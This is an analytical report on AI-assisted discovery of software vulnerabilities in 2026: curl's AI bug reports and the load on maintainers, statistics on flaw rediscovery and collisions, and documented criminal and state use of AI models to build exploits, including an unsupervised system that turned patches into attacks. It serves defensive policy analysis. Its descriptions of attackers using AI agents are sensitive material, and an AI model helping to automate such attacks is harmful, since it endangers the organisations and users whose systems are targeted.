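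In August, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security also listed no flaws. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) says that AISLE then ran its own system and sent 29 reports, and that the company counts six new CVE entries from that search. AISLE has a product to sell, but the CVE entries are public, so curl clearly still had flaws when the other two tools listed none.

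At the end of October, a curl maintainer signed the project up for a new Anthropic service. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes it as an optional fast track that sends projects the models' reports without human review. On 5 November, an automated email arrived with 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 other bugs. Claude had rated one of the 45 medium and the rest low.

| The curl team's verdict | Reports |
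|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

*curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) lists the verdicts on 45 reports. Of these, 41 (91%) pointed to a real problem, which is close to the 94.2% that Anthropic publishes for its reviewed findings, but only five (11%) were vulnerabilities. One report proposed a fix that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Stenberg concludes that the reports were of high quality but far too often labelled bugs as vulnerabilities.

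News coverage used an earlier count. VulnCheck and Poireault both reported that, of the first 34 findings, the team had confirmed six as vulnerabilities and rejected 19. The final count was five confirmed out of 45, so the team must have changed its mind about at least one of the six.

The curl team has also been raising its threshold for a low-severity vulnerability. It now treats many far-fetched problems as ordinary bugs, though it would once have given them CVE numbers, so part of the 11% reflects this stricter standard. Maintainers' ratings are the best available, but their standards can change, and an overloaded project has good reason to be strict about what it calls a vulnerability.

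Stenberg sees some value in the reports. By mid-November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, and in recent months every report had involved AI to some extent. A memory-safe programming language would probably have prevented only 14 of the 81. Most of the rest are probably logic errors, which fuzzers tend to miss.

### The load on maintainers

Until early 2026, the usual complaint about AI bug reports was that they were made up. Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that such reports had practically disappeared at curl since the spring. The reports now number in the hundreds and are typically correct. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the same shift.

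Accurate reports are in some ways harder to deal with than inaccurate ones, because a maintainer can't throw them away. Each may be hundreds of lines long and repetitive, and somebody has to work out whether the problem matters. AI reports usually include a working demonstration of the fault, which saves time. They sometimes include a usable fix, but more often a person has to write it. Eleven of the bugs from the November email were still open two weeks later.

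Many of these bugs have never affected a user. Models test unusual combinations of curl's options that no real application is likely to use, and report any failures. Stenberg would like to reject more of these reports, but the CVE system has an appeals process, so if the curl project declines to assign a CVE number to a real vulnerability, someone else can.

Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low and medium flaws in public, where anyone can help to assess and fix them. Only high and critical flaws stay private, and in recent years more than 90% of reports have been below that level. Stenberg admits that the change gives attackers slightly longer to exploit the lesser flaws before a corrected release is out. The project accepted this because the volume of reports had brought its main maintainers close to the limit of what they could do. Counts of discovered flaws do not include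 this added risk.

In May, Anthropic attributed the small number of fixes partly to overloaded maintainers and partly to how recent its reports were. By 20 August, at least 90 days had passed since it reported each of the 1,596 findings it had sent by 22 May. In early September, it counted 421 patches. Even if all of them were for those findings, about three-quarters of the findings had no known patch.

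The share of neglected vulnerabilities may be lower than three-quarters. Anthropic had sent 1,129 of the 1,596 without an outside check, so the total included an unknown number of false alarms, repeats and bugs that weren't worth fixing. Anthropic had also missed some patches that came without an advisory. But a shortage of people to do the work seems the most likely explanation for much of the rest, especially as some maintainers had asked for fewer reports.

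Companies fix flaws in their own code faster than open-source projects fix flaws reported to them. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a scanning tool for business customers, companies used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies patching their own code, while an open-source fix usually needs a volunteer and a round of private reporting.

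Anthropic has begun to fund repairs as well as searches. TNW (2026) reports that in August the company set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security, partly for patching flaws in widely used projects. But credits pay for the use of a model, and curl is short of experienced people who can decide whether a report matters.

Sending fewer and better reports may help more. KIberblick's publisher runs a small AI search and checks every finding before a maintainer sees it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, an average of eight per project, and the maintainers have fixed 80% of them. By contrast, curl received 45 unchecked reports in a single email. The publisher's figures are self-reported, and the projects it searches may be easier to repair than the ones Anthropic searches.

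## When two searchers find the same flaw

How much a fix protects users depends partly on whether an attacker would have found the same flaw. A collision happens when two parties independently find the same unpublished flaw. If collisions are common, each fix is likely to deprive an attacker of a flaw they could have used, but attackers lose little from a defender's fixes when a program has so many flaws that two searchers rarely find the same one.

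### A worked example

Suppose a defender's AI agent finds 200 flaws in a program and an attacker's agent finds 150, with 30 flaws on both lists. When the maintainers fix the 200 flaws the defender found, the attacker loses 30, or 20% of its list, and still has 120.

An attacker with 120 flaws left will be barely affected by the loss. An attacker with only three flaws, each with a 20% chance of being on the defender's list, loses all three less than 1% of the time. If the chance were 80%, they would lose all three about half the time.

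The overlap also gives an estimate of how many flaws there are to find. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count fish: they mark some, release them, and see what share of the next catch has marks. If the two searches are independent, the defender should have found the same share of all the flaws as of the attacker's flaws, which is 20%. The 200 flaws are then 20% of the total:

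total = 200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000

Between them, the two agents found 320 different flaws, so 680 remain that neither has found.

This estimate is too low if both agents use similar models, which tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones. Suppose the program has 100 easy flaws and 1,650 hard ones. The defender finds 50 easy and 150 hard flaws, and the attacker finds 40 easy and 110 hard. If chance alone determines the overlap within each group, they share 20 easy flaws and 10 hard ones. The lists are as long as before and still share 30 flaws, so the formula still gives 1,000, but the program actually has 1,750. Any flaws that neither model could find would add to the true total without changing the estimate.

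This error can be large. GPT-5.5 made repeated attempts to find the 110 web flaws listed by Liu, Dai and colleagues. It found about 18 per attempt, and the published counts imply that two attempts had nine in common on average. Capture-recapture would then estimate a total of about 35 flaws, less than a third of the actual 110. Repeated runs of one model are an extreme case, and two different models should give a better estimate.

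The formula can also overestimate the total if the defender concentrates on one half of the code and the attacker on the other, because they will find few of the same flaws.

### Rescorla's doubts about finding flaws

In the early 2000s, Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* asked whether finding and publishing flaws made users any safer. In Rescorla's model, a researcher who finds a flaw can report it or keep quiet. If the researcher reports it, the vendor publishes a fix, and attackers who learn of the flaw exploit machines that nobody has updated. If the researcher keeps quiet, the flaw does no harm unless an attacker also finds it. In that case, attackers exploit it secretly for a time, then it becomes public and the same attacks on machines that haven't been updated follow.

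Let p be the probability that an attacker eventually finds the flaw. Reporting it reduces the expected harm only if

p × (harm from secret attacks + harm from public attacks) > harm from public attacks

If secret and public attacks do equal harm, p must be above 50%. If secret attacks do a quarter as much harm as public ones, p must be above 80%. But if users install fixes so quickly that public attacks do only a tenth as much harm as secret ones, a p of just over 9% is enough. Rescorla therefore thought automatic updates would strengthen the case for disclosure, and that attackers who could quickly build attacks from patches would weaken it. AI models have made building those attacks much faster, as Xiao and colleagues' tests showed.

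Rescorla had no direct count of collisions and estimated p from the rate at which people found flaws. If researchers were using up a limited supply, they should find fewer as a program gets older. Rescorla found no clear decline in the four operating systems examined, including Windows NT 4.0. This is consistent with an almost unlimited supply, which would make collisions extremely rare. Rescorla acknowledged that some do occur, and suggested that a few obvious flaws might be found repeatedly while most are never found twice.

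A second analysis, which Rescorla deliberately biased in favour of disclosure, did show a decline. Its fitted curve implies about a 22% chance each year that someone finds a given flaw. Even so, Rescorla saw no net benefit, because disclosure causes harm now to prevent harm that might be years away.

The low estimates of p rest on the assumption that researchers find flaws in random order. Rescorla thought this roughly true because different researchers examine different parts of a program. In a mailing-list debate about the paper, a critic objected that experts in the same field tend to think alike. Rescorla (2004) replied that they wouldn't necessarily find the same bugs. The objection is stronger for AI agents, since two copies of one model are much more alike than two human experts.

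Later work also cast doubt on the idea that the supply of flaws is unlimited. Ozment found evidence that flaws in the operating system OpenBSD were being found more slowly over time, and strong anecdotal evidence that different people had found the same flaws. Rescorla had limited his conclusion to the routine publication of familiar kinds of flaws, and thought that research on finding flaws automatically might well be worthwhile.

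### Two attempts to count collisions

Two studies counted collisions directly and got very different results. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), from the research organisation RAND, examined a private group's stock of about 200 exploits and the zero-days they used. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), which calls a collision a "rediscovery", used reports to the developers of four widely used pieces of software.

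| | Ablon and Bogart | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws studied | About 200, found or bought for use in exploits | 2,679, mostly of high or critical severity |
| What counts as a collision | Someone else finds the flaw and makes it public | A second party reports the flaw before the fix is public |
| Rate within three months | 0.87% | 9.5% for Chrome, 20.2% for Android |
| Rate within a year | 5.76% | 10.8% for Chrome, 21.9% for Android |

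Herr and colleagues' overall rate was 12.7%. It includes 14.0% for Firefox and 3.5% for OpenSSL, which had only two collisions among 57 flaws.

The gap exists partly because the studies compare different pairs of searchers. Herr and colleagues counted any two parties who reported the same flaw, including an outside researcher and Google's own automatic fuzzing system. Ablon and Bogart compared a specialised private group with everyone who publishes flaws. They suggest that the two groups may look for different flaws, and that fuzzing often finds different flaws from those people find by reading code.

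The age of the flaws probably matters too. About a quarter of the exploits in RAND's data lasted less than 18 months before their flaws became public, although the average was 6.9 years. Any stock contains old flaws that have already survived this risky early period, so it should lose a smaller share each year than a set of new finds. Herr and colleagues started counting as soon as someone reported a flaw.

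Both methods also miss collisions. Ablon and Bogart couldn't count a second finder who kept the flaw secret, as an attacker would. Herr and colleagues stopped counting when a fix was published, because people then have little reason to report the flaw again. Some records also left out duplicate discoveries made before the fix. Two groups found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one of them.

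Herr and colleagues published their data, so their figures are easier to check than RAND's, whose data remain private. Checking has already mattered because an earlier version of their paper counted some duplicates that Google's software had generated automatically. Correcting the Chrome and Firefox data lowered both rates by about three percentage points.

Neither study measures how often a criminal finds a flaw that a defender is keeping quiet about. RAND's comparison is closer to that case because it includes a group that made exploits, but it covers far fewer flaws. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that a low enough rate of rediscovery would rarely favour a government telling the vendor about a flaw it could keep secret for its own use. Ablon and Bogart also give the opposing argument that any chance of an adversary finding the flaw may be too much if the harm would be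 severe.

### Duplicate reports of AI finds

Since early 2026, maintainers of the Linux kernel have received many duplicate reports of flaws found with AI. Willy Tarreau, one of the maintainers, said that the kernel's private security list used to get two or three reports a week and now gets five to ten a day, most of them correct (quoted in Willison, 2026). He was also seeing duplicates every day, found by different people possibly using different tools, which "never happened before".

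If "every day" means about one duplicate a day, 10% to 20% of the reports were duplicates, about the same as the rates Herr and colleagues found for browsers and phones. But duplication has probably grown since. In May, Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, complained of "enormous duplication", according to GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great but they're making the security* (2026). Torvalds also said maintainers often had to reply that a fix had been public for a week or a month, so some of these duplicates weren't collisions.

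Other projects report collisions too. In the security mailing list discussion *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at Red Hat, described independent groups using AI to find the same flaw while the first report was still secret. Greg KH (2026), another kernel maintainer, replied that the kernel was getting such duplicates within the few days it takes to merge a fix.

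These are experienced people describing what they see, but none of them gives a rate. ROI AI (2026) disagreed in the same discussion, having sent about a dozen reports to one major project without any being called a duplicate. That isn't strong evidence against frequent collisions, because if each report had a 15% chance of being a duplicate, a dozen reports would still include no duplicates about one time in seven.

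More duplicates could come from a larger number of searchers, and not necessarily from AI agents thinking alike. Suppose each searcher has an independent 2% chance of finding a particular flaw. With ten other searchers, the chance that at least one finds it is 18%, and with 100 it is 87%. The flaw is then much less likely to stay secret, even though the overlap between any two searchers remains small. For a maintainer deciding how long to keep a report private, the chance that anyone else has the flaw matters more than that overlap.

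News can also lead many people to search the same code. For example, some of the curl flaws found after Stenberg's post about Mythos may not have been fully independent finds. Herr and colleagues raised the same problem in 2017, when people could follow well-known researchers to promising targets.

There is less evidence about how much different models' findings overlap. GPT-5.5 had already found the most severe of the new flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol found, but both models come from OpenAI and are presumably similar. The overlap is probably partial, since different models succeeded on different flaws in the early CyberGym tests, and AISLE found curl flaws that Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools had missed. A defender can therefore benefit from running a second model, but attackers using a different model may also find flaws that the defender missed.

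### Findings fixed before Anthropic reported them

Project Glasswing provides some evidence on different companies finding the same flaw. In September 2026, Garrity counted 18 findings in Anthropic's public ledger that someone had fixed before Anthropic reported them. That is less than 1% of the 2,736 entries then in the ledger, but most entries were still hidden, so Garrity couldn't check them.

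Garrity doesn't say how many findings had been revealed. If the revealed findings were mainly the 449 marked as fixed, withdrawn or duplicate, the share would be about 4%. That figure is rough because Anthropic may have revealed other entries too.

The 18 fixes also don't prove 18 collisions, because programmers sometimes remove a flaw without recognising it, for instance when they rewrite old code. Ablon and Bogart found that some of the flaws in RAND's data had disappeared this way. At least one of Anthropic's findings was a real collision, though. VulnCheck traced it to AISLE, which had found the flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report.

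In these cases, the delay before Anthropic's report may have done little harm, since the flaw was fixed anyway. But if a second defender can find a flaw, an attacker may be able to find it too, and wouldn't tell the maintainers. The count of 18 can't include any flaw that only an attacker had found.

### Holding reports and keeping secrets

At RAND's rate, a company that holds 1,000 unreported flaws for three months should expect others to find about nine of them. At Herr and colleagues' rates, others would find 95 in software like Chrome and about 200 in software like Android. The difference matters for Anthropic's backlog of confirmed but unreported findings. Given what maintainers now report, the higher rates seem a better guide for flaws found with widely available models.

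This is a strong argument for telling maintainers early, but sending them every finding at once would not help if they have no time to fix the flaws. Collisions could help determine which reports to send first. ROI AI suggests treating a duplicate as a sign that a flaw is urgent, and Herr and colleagues similarly proposed that, among equally severe flaws, those most likely to be found again should be fixed first.

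Whether to make a report public is a separate decision. Bachmeyer (2026), in the same mailing-list discussion, argues that maintainers should assume attackers already know about any flaw found with a public model, and should work on the fix in public if secrecy would slow it. The argument is weaker for a flaw found with a restricted model such as Mythos Preview, because fewer attackers can run the same search.

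The Linux kernel project has adopted a version of this policy. Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* tells anyone who finds a bug with AI to treat it as public, because several researchers often find the same bug on the same day. It also asks them not to publish the input that triggers the bug. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing* says these reports now go directly to the relevant maintainers instead of the private security list, where reporters couldn't see what others had sent.

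Keeping the triggering input private makes an attack harder, but Madhavapeddy's experience with the cohttp flaw suggests that an agent may not need that input. A public report therefore helps attackers who hadn't found the flaw. That risk may be acceptable if the kernel's maintainers can merge a fix in a few days, but it is much harder to justify for a project that takes months.

Shorter deadlines have a similar drawback if they expire before a fix is ready, and their benefit may be smaller than it seems. In Herr and colleagues' data, 6.9% of Chrome flaws had a collision within one month and 9.5% within three, while for Android the figures were 13.9% and 20.2%. Cutting secrecy from 90 days to 30 would have avoided only about three in ten of the collisions seen in those 90 days. The true reduction may be larger, since the study stopped counting once a fix was public. But if AI now produces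 duplicates within days, an attacker would have plenty of time to find the same flaw even under a 30-day limit, unless the maintainers fixed it within days.

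## What attackers have been seen to do

An attacker who finds the same flaw as a defender may never use it, and tests of exploit writing show only what a model can do to a prepared target with its safeguards off. Evidence about real attackers comes from break-ins that security firms investigate, accounts that AI developers monitor and, occasionally, a server that an attacker left unsecured. This evidence is much patchier than test results, and investigators often have to infer that the attacker used AI.

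### A criminal zero-day in May 2026

On 11 May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believes attackers developed with AI. Prominent criminals planned together to use it against many organisations at once. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication (a second login check, such as a code from a phone) in a popular open-source tool for managing systems through a web browser. The attacker still needed a valid username and password.

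Google has "high confidence" that an AI model helped the criminals find the flaw and write the exploit. The exploit resembles textbook code, with explanatory comments, detailed help menus and a CVSS severity score that the model seems to have made up. Criminals writing code for themselves have little reason to include any of these. Google doesn't believe the criminals used its own model, Gemini.

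The style of the code is good evidence that a model wrote the exploit. It is weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model for the code. Google also points to the kind of flaw, an exception the developer had written into the login checks that defeated their purpose. A fuzzer would probably miss this. A language model can notice that the code contradicts the developer's apparent intent, but a careful human reader could too.

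Google reported the flaw to the tool's vendor, which has since fixed it. Google says its discovery may have prevented the attack. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the criminals' mistakes probably also interfered with their use of the exploit.

Some accounts wrongly say that the mass attack took place. For example, a Chinese-language summary of Google Cloud's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* on the site TraeAI says attackers used the exploit on a large scale. Google's wording may have contributed to the confusion. Its announcement, *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, first describes an attacker "using a zero-day exploit" and only then explains that the wide-scale attack was a plan. Google has not described any victims.

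### State-linked groups

The May report also covers groups that work for governments, and its clearest example involves known flaws. APT45, a group linked to North Korea, sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published flaws and check whether exploits for them worked. Google thinks it would be impractical for the group to manage so many exploits without AI. A large collection lets an attacker pick whichever exploit fits the software a victim has failed to update.

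Other groups were looking for novel flaws. UNC2814, which SiliconANGLE describes as allegedly linked to China, tried to get Gemini to help find flaws in home and office routers and in file-transfer software. Google doesn't mention any flaws the group found this way. Another group with suspected links to China used AI agents to probe a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform, apparently with little human direction.

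Google can see what people ask Gemini, so it has unusually direct evidence of what some of these groups wanted. But the report doesn't connect APT45's prompts to any particular break-in, so they are better evidence of intent than of harm.

### From patch to attack without a person

By September, attackers were giving AI agents longer tasks. In one case, described in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, attackers used agents to break into a cloud system, then plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details in under six hours. Google had still not seen an attack run from start to finish without human help, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*.

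The November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes an AI system that Google found on a server its operator had left exposed (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*). The system compares popular web applications before and after each patch, looks for the flaw that the patch corrects, writes an exploit and runs it. No person has to approve any of these steps.

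The server also held data stolen from victims. Google thinks the operator was mainly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. Comments in a configuration file were in Russian, and one called the system a pilot, according to Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*.

It isn't clear how much of the stolen data the AI system was responsible for. The same server held ordinary tools for guessing passwords and controlling hacked websites, so the operator had other ways to break in. Neither Riley nor Markovic reports how many of the system's exploits worked. The find does show that someone outside a laboratory had automated turning patches into attacks, which Xiao and colleagues' tests had suggested was possible.

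A campaign against PaperCut, which makes software for managing printers, seems to have done more damage. Attackers were already using two PaperCut flaws as zero-days in late August. Within a day of the flaws becoming public, security researchers had used language models to write working exploits. Four days after publication, GreyNoise, which monitors attacks across the internet, tracked a new campaign that hit hundreds of organisations. At one organisation, the attackers gained administrator control of the network within minutes. Riley reports that these attackers probably used language models to build their exploits, but doesn't give the evidence.

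If that is right, PaperCut is the most harmful of these cases. The part that involved AI began only after the flaws were public, and nothing in Riley's account suggests that the earlier attackers used AI to find them.

Attackers have also adopted free AI agents built for authorised security testing. On 13 November, the FBI warned that attackers had been using one of these programs since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare, energy and other sectors. Markovic says such programs can find and exploit simple flaws and adapt their tactics to what they encounter. But Google considers methods such as using stolen passwords and attacking unpatched systems familiar, and thinks the new problem is their speed and scale.

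Many AI-written exploits don't work, and Google says defenders now have to deal with large numbers of them. VulnCheck counted more than 14,400 exploits for flaws catalogued in 2025, and linked much of that year's growth to AI-generated code, some of which was useless or misleading. The number of exploits in circulation is therefore a poor measure of the danger.

### Google's count of exploited flaws

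Individual cases can't show whether attacks are becoming more common. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, published on 30 September 2026, examines records of disclosure and exploitation from January 2025 to August 2026. The table uses the main figures that Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, with totals given as monthly averages.

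| | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws | 127 | 141 |
| Exploited flaws per month | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| Exploited zero-days per month | 8 | 11 |
| Exploited flaws that Google rates high risk | 28 | 75 |

Exploitation grew by about two-thirds, but the number of newly published flaws also grew, from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Attackers have exploited only 0.23% of the flaws published in those eight months. That percentage will probably rise, since they have had little time to exploit the newest ones.

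Greig reports that Google attributes the growth to attackers' rapid use of high-risk exploits "rather than a flood of new zero-days". The figures only partly support this. If the totals and the zero-day averages cover the same flaws, exploited N-days rose from 2.6 to 6.6 a month, proportionally much faster than zero-days did. But zero-days still account for three of the seven extra flaws a month and about 60% of the 2026 total.

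Attackers exploited 22 zero-days in August, which raised the monthly average. The other seven months averaged nine or ten, slightly above the 2025 level. August may be the start of a steeper rise or just an unusual month.

These statistics also can't show how much of the growth is due to AI. Google says only that attackers may find it more efficient to use AI on patches and other published information than to look for zero-days. Riley reports that this may be because a patch gives the model limited material to examine. But exploitation was already rising before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. Rapid7, another security company, counted 146 newly published serious flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 the year before.

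The study also suggests that flaws found with AI are more serious than others. Half of them let an attacker run code remotely on the victim's machine, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google rates 39% of the AI-found flaws low risk, compared with 69% of the rest. Google thinks this is largely because researchers tend to point AI agents at important software. The comparison leaves out many AI-found flaws, because CVE records have no standard label for them and cloud companies often fix flaws in their own services without requesting a CVE number.

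### A mean of minus seven days

A widely quoted statistic seems to show that attackers usually exploit flaws before a fix exists. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report of Google's incident-response business, estimates that the mean time-to-exploit was minus seven days in 2025. Time-to-exploit runs from the release of a patch to the first known attack, so it is negative if the attack came first. The mean was 63 days in 2018 and minus one day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

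Czarniak (2026), in *Demystifying AI Exploits*, a post from Mandiant, takes this to mean that vulnerabilities are "often exploited a week before a patch even exists." That doesn't follow from a mean. Suppose attackers exploit ten flaws, eight of them for the first time five days after the patch and two of them 55 days before it:

mean = (8 × 5 − 2 × 55) / 10 = −7 days

In this example, 80% of the flaws were not attacked before their patches came out, and the median first attack came five days after the patch. No flaw was attacked a week before its patch. Long-running zero-days can have a large effect on the mean. One that a spy agency used quietly for a year before its patch would cancel out, in the mean, 73 flaws that attackers first used five days after theirs.

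The mean can also fall without attackers getting faster. If investigators learn from older records that a zero-day attack began three months earlier than they had thought, the time-to-exploit for that flaw drops by three months. The mean covers only the small minority of flaws that attackers exploited.

Mandiant's figure shows that some attackers had a substantial head start, and installing patches quickly would not have stopped those attacks. It doesn't show how many flaws this applies to, which defenders need to know when deciding how much to rely on patching.

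### VulnCheck's first half of 2026

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) gives the whole distribution instead of a mean. It covers 495 flaws whose first evidence of exploitation appeared between January and June. Garrity's *State of Exploitation 2026* reports 884 such flaws for 2025.

| First known exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day the CVE entry was published | 29% | 23% |
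| 1 to 31 days later | 9% | 15% |
| 32 days to a year later | 26% | 32% |
| 1 to 4 years later | 24% | 19% |
| More than 4 years later | 13% | 11% |

The share of flaws that attackers exploited by the day of publication fell, while the share they first exploited during the following month rose by about two-thirds. This could mean that attackers are getting faster at using published information, but it could also have other causes. Even so, in about 61% of cases the first evidence of an attack came more than a month after publication. If a fix was available, users who installed it within a month would have avoided most of those attacks.

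The median time from publication of a CVE entry to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, according to VulnCheck figures in Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. This is compatible with Mandiant's mean of minus seven days, which counts from the patch. VulnCheck's figures also include flaws that had been public for years, and a median is much less sensitive than a mean to a few very long zero-day campaigns.

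VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* found evidence that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, or 1.3%, about the same as its 1.4% for all flaws. So far, then, the AI-found flaws that Google considers more serious do not seem to attract more attacks. As with the flaws credited to Anthropic, recent publication and early fixes may be keeping the number low.

### Harm from known and novel flaws

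Exploits of software flaws were the most common single cause of break-ins in both Mandiant's and IBM's data, but most break-ins began in other ways, such as fraudulent phone calls. Among the cases in which Mandiant could identify the point of entry, 32% began with an exploit, ComplexDiscovery reports. IBM's figure is 40%.

Google's counts imply that about 60% of exploited flaws were zero-days in 2026, while VulnCheck puts 23% in its closest category. One reason for the gap is that Google counts only flaws published in 2026, whereas about 30% of VulnCheck's had been public for more than a year. The two companies also use different cut-off dates, which matters because a flaw can have a patch before it has a CVE entry. VulnCheck's count is more relevant to the risk from known flaws because it includes the older ones that attackers still use.

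Neither count measures harm, because a flaw used against one embassy counts the same as a flaw used against a thousand companies. An attacker with a zero-day has some reason to use it sparingly, since each use could expose it, whereas anyone can use a flaw once it is public. Help Net Security describes a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint that at least two groups exploited before the patch and three more exploited afterwards. Known flaws therefore probably account for most victims, although nobody has published a total.

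Zero-days may do more harm per victim. Google tracked 90 of them in 2025 and found that 48% targeted business technology, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Threat Intelligence Group warns enterprise systems increasingly targeted by zero-day exploits* (2026). This includes security and networking equipment, where a single break-in can give an attacker access to much of a company.

Zero-days also matter in ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment. VulnCheck reports that 56.4% of the 2025 flaws used in such attacks first came to light because someone was exploiting them as zero-days. But the first attacker wasn't necessarily a ransomware gang, and many victims may have been hit after the patch was released, so the figure is limited evidence of how much damage the flaws did while they were unknown.

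The few public cases that connect AI-written exploits to victims, such as PaperCut and the exposed server, involve flaws that were already public. Google has reported one AI-built zero-day, which it may have stopped before anyone used it. On this evidence, AI has so far added more to the harm from known flaws than to the harm from novel ones, but the evidence is thin and especially likely to miss novel flaws.

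### What investigators can't see

An exploit works the same way whether a person or a model wrote it, and the victim's records usually show the attack but not whether AI was involved. Google recognised AI's role in the May case because the criminals had left the model's comments in their code, and in the November case because someone had left a server exposed. A more careful group would have removed the comments and secured the server, leaving Google without that evidence.

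John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told SiliconANGLE in May that for each zero-day traced to AI, "there are probably many more out there." That is plausible, but it is an expert's guess about cases nobody has found. By September, he was willing to assume that all attackers used AI "in some capacity". If so, we learn very little from knowing that an attacker used AI, because the model might have found a zero-day or only corrected the grammar in an email. It would be more useful to know whether the attack would have happened without the model, but investigators can rarely determine that from the traces an attack leaves.

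AI agents that carry out break-ins are easier to notice for now. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026), a study from the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes campaigns in which agents used standard tools but left distinctive traces. Google says that current agent programs "trade stealth for velocity" and expects them to become harder to detect. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent careless attackers and easily detected software.

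Attacks on known flaws are also easier to track than attacks on novel ones. Once a flaw is public, defenders can work out what an attack on it looks like and search their records for it. An attack on an unknown flaw, or zero-day, is counted only if someone notices damage or something else suspicious and traces it to the cause, so the counts understate the use of zero-days by an unknown amount. Jibunoh and colleagues cite an average of 312 days between a zero-day's first use and its discovery. If that average still holds, many of the zero-days that attackers began using in August 2026 will not be discovered until the summer of 2027.

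## Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Records of attacks are too incomplete to show whether AI has so far helped attackers more than defenders, so most of the debate is about how people build, attack and repair software. Scholars call the relative ease of attack and defence the offence-defence balance, a term from the study of war. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Georgetown University researcher Lohn (2025) collected nine common arguments that attackers have the advantage in computer security and nine that defenders do, then considered how AI would affect each. Lohn found too many separate effects for a single answer, and thought it more useful to ask how AI shifts the balance than which side was ahead before. For example, a hospital that criminals could already break into easily is worse off because of AI only if AI leads to more break-ins or worse ones.

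### The case for defenders

The optimistic argument has four premises: defenders can search their own code first, the code contains a limited number of flaws, people can write and install fixes, and developers can check new code before releasing it.

A developer can search a program for vulnerabilities before anyone outside the company has a copy. Lohn adds that defenders can use as much computing power as they can pay for, while an attacker inside someone else's network can't scan a gigabyte of the victim's software, or copy it out, without risking detection. Defenders lose this advantage with open-source code, which an attacker can download and search in private. Most organisations run software that other people wrote, so they depend on its makers to search it. But one search by the makers can protect every user, and AI companies can give those makers a new model before anyone else, as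 Anthropic did with Project Glasswing.

The claim that flaws are limited in number comes from a model by Garfinkel and Dafoe, which Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, summarise. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find some of them at random. The defender fixes everything it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed:

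usable flaws = flaws the attacker finds × (1 − flaws the defender finds / 100)

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use, on average |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When both sides have weak tools, they mostly find different flaws, and better tools help the attacker. Once each side can find more than half of the flaws, further improvement helps the defender. Nobody knows what share of the flaws in real programs each side can find. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) suggests that the randomness of AI searches could lead the two sides to different flaws, which would favour attackers. However, the duplicate reports that maintainers now receive suggest that separate searches find the same flaws, which would favour defenders.

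A stronger objection is that the number of flaws isn't fixed. Murphy and Stone note that new features, and even bug fixes, can introduce more. Suppose programmers add ten flaws a month to a large program and defenders remove 5% of the existing ones each month. The total settles at 200, because defenders then remove ten a month. If a better model lets them remove 20% a month, the total settles at 50. If AI also helps programmers write three times as much code, with three times as many flaws, the total settles at 150. Defenders still gain in this example, but they would lose if new flaws increased more than fourfold. Either way, they have to keep searching for as long as the program changes.

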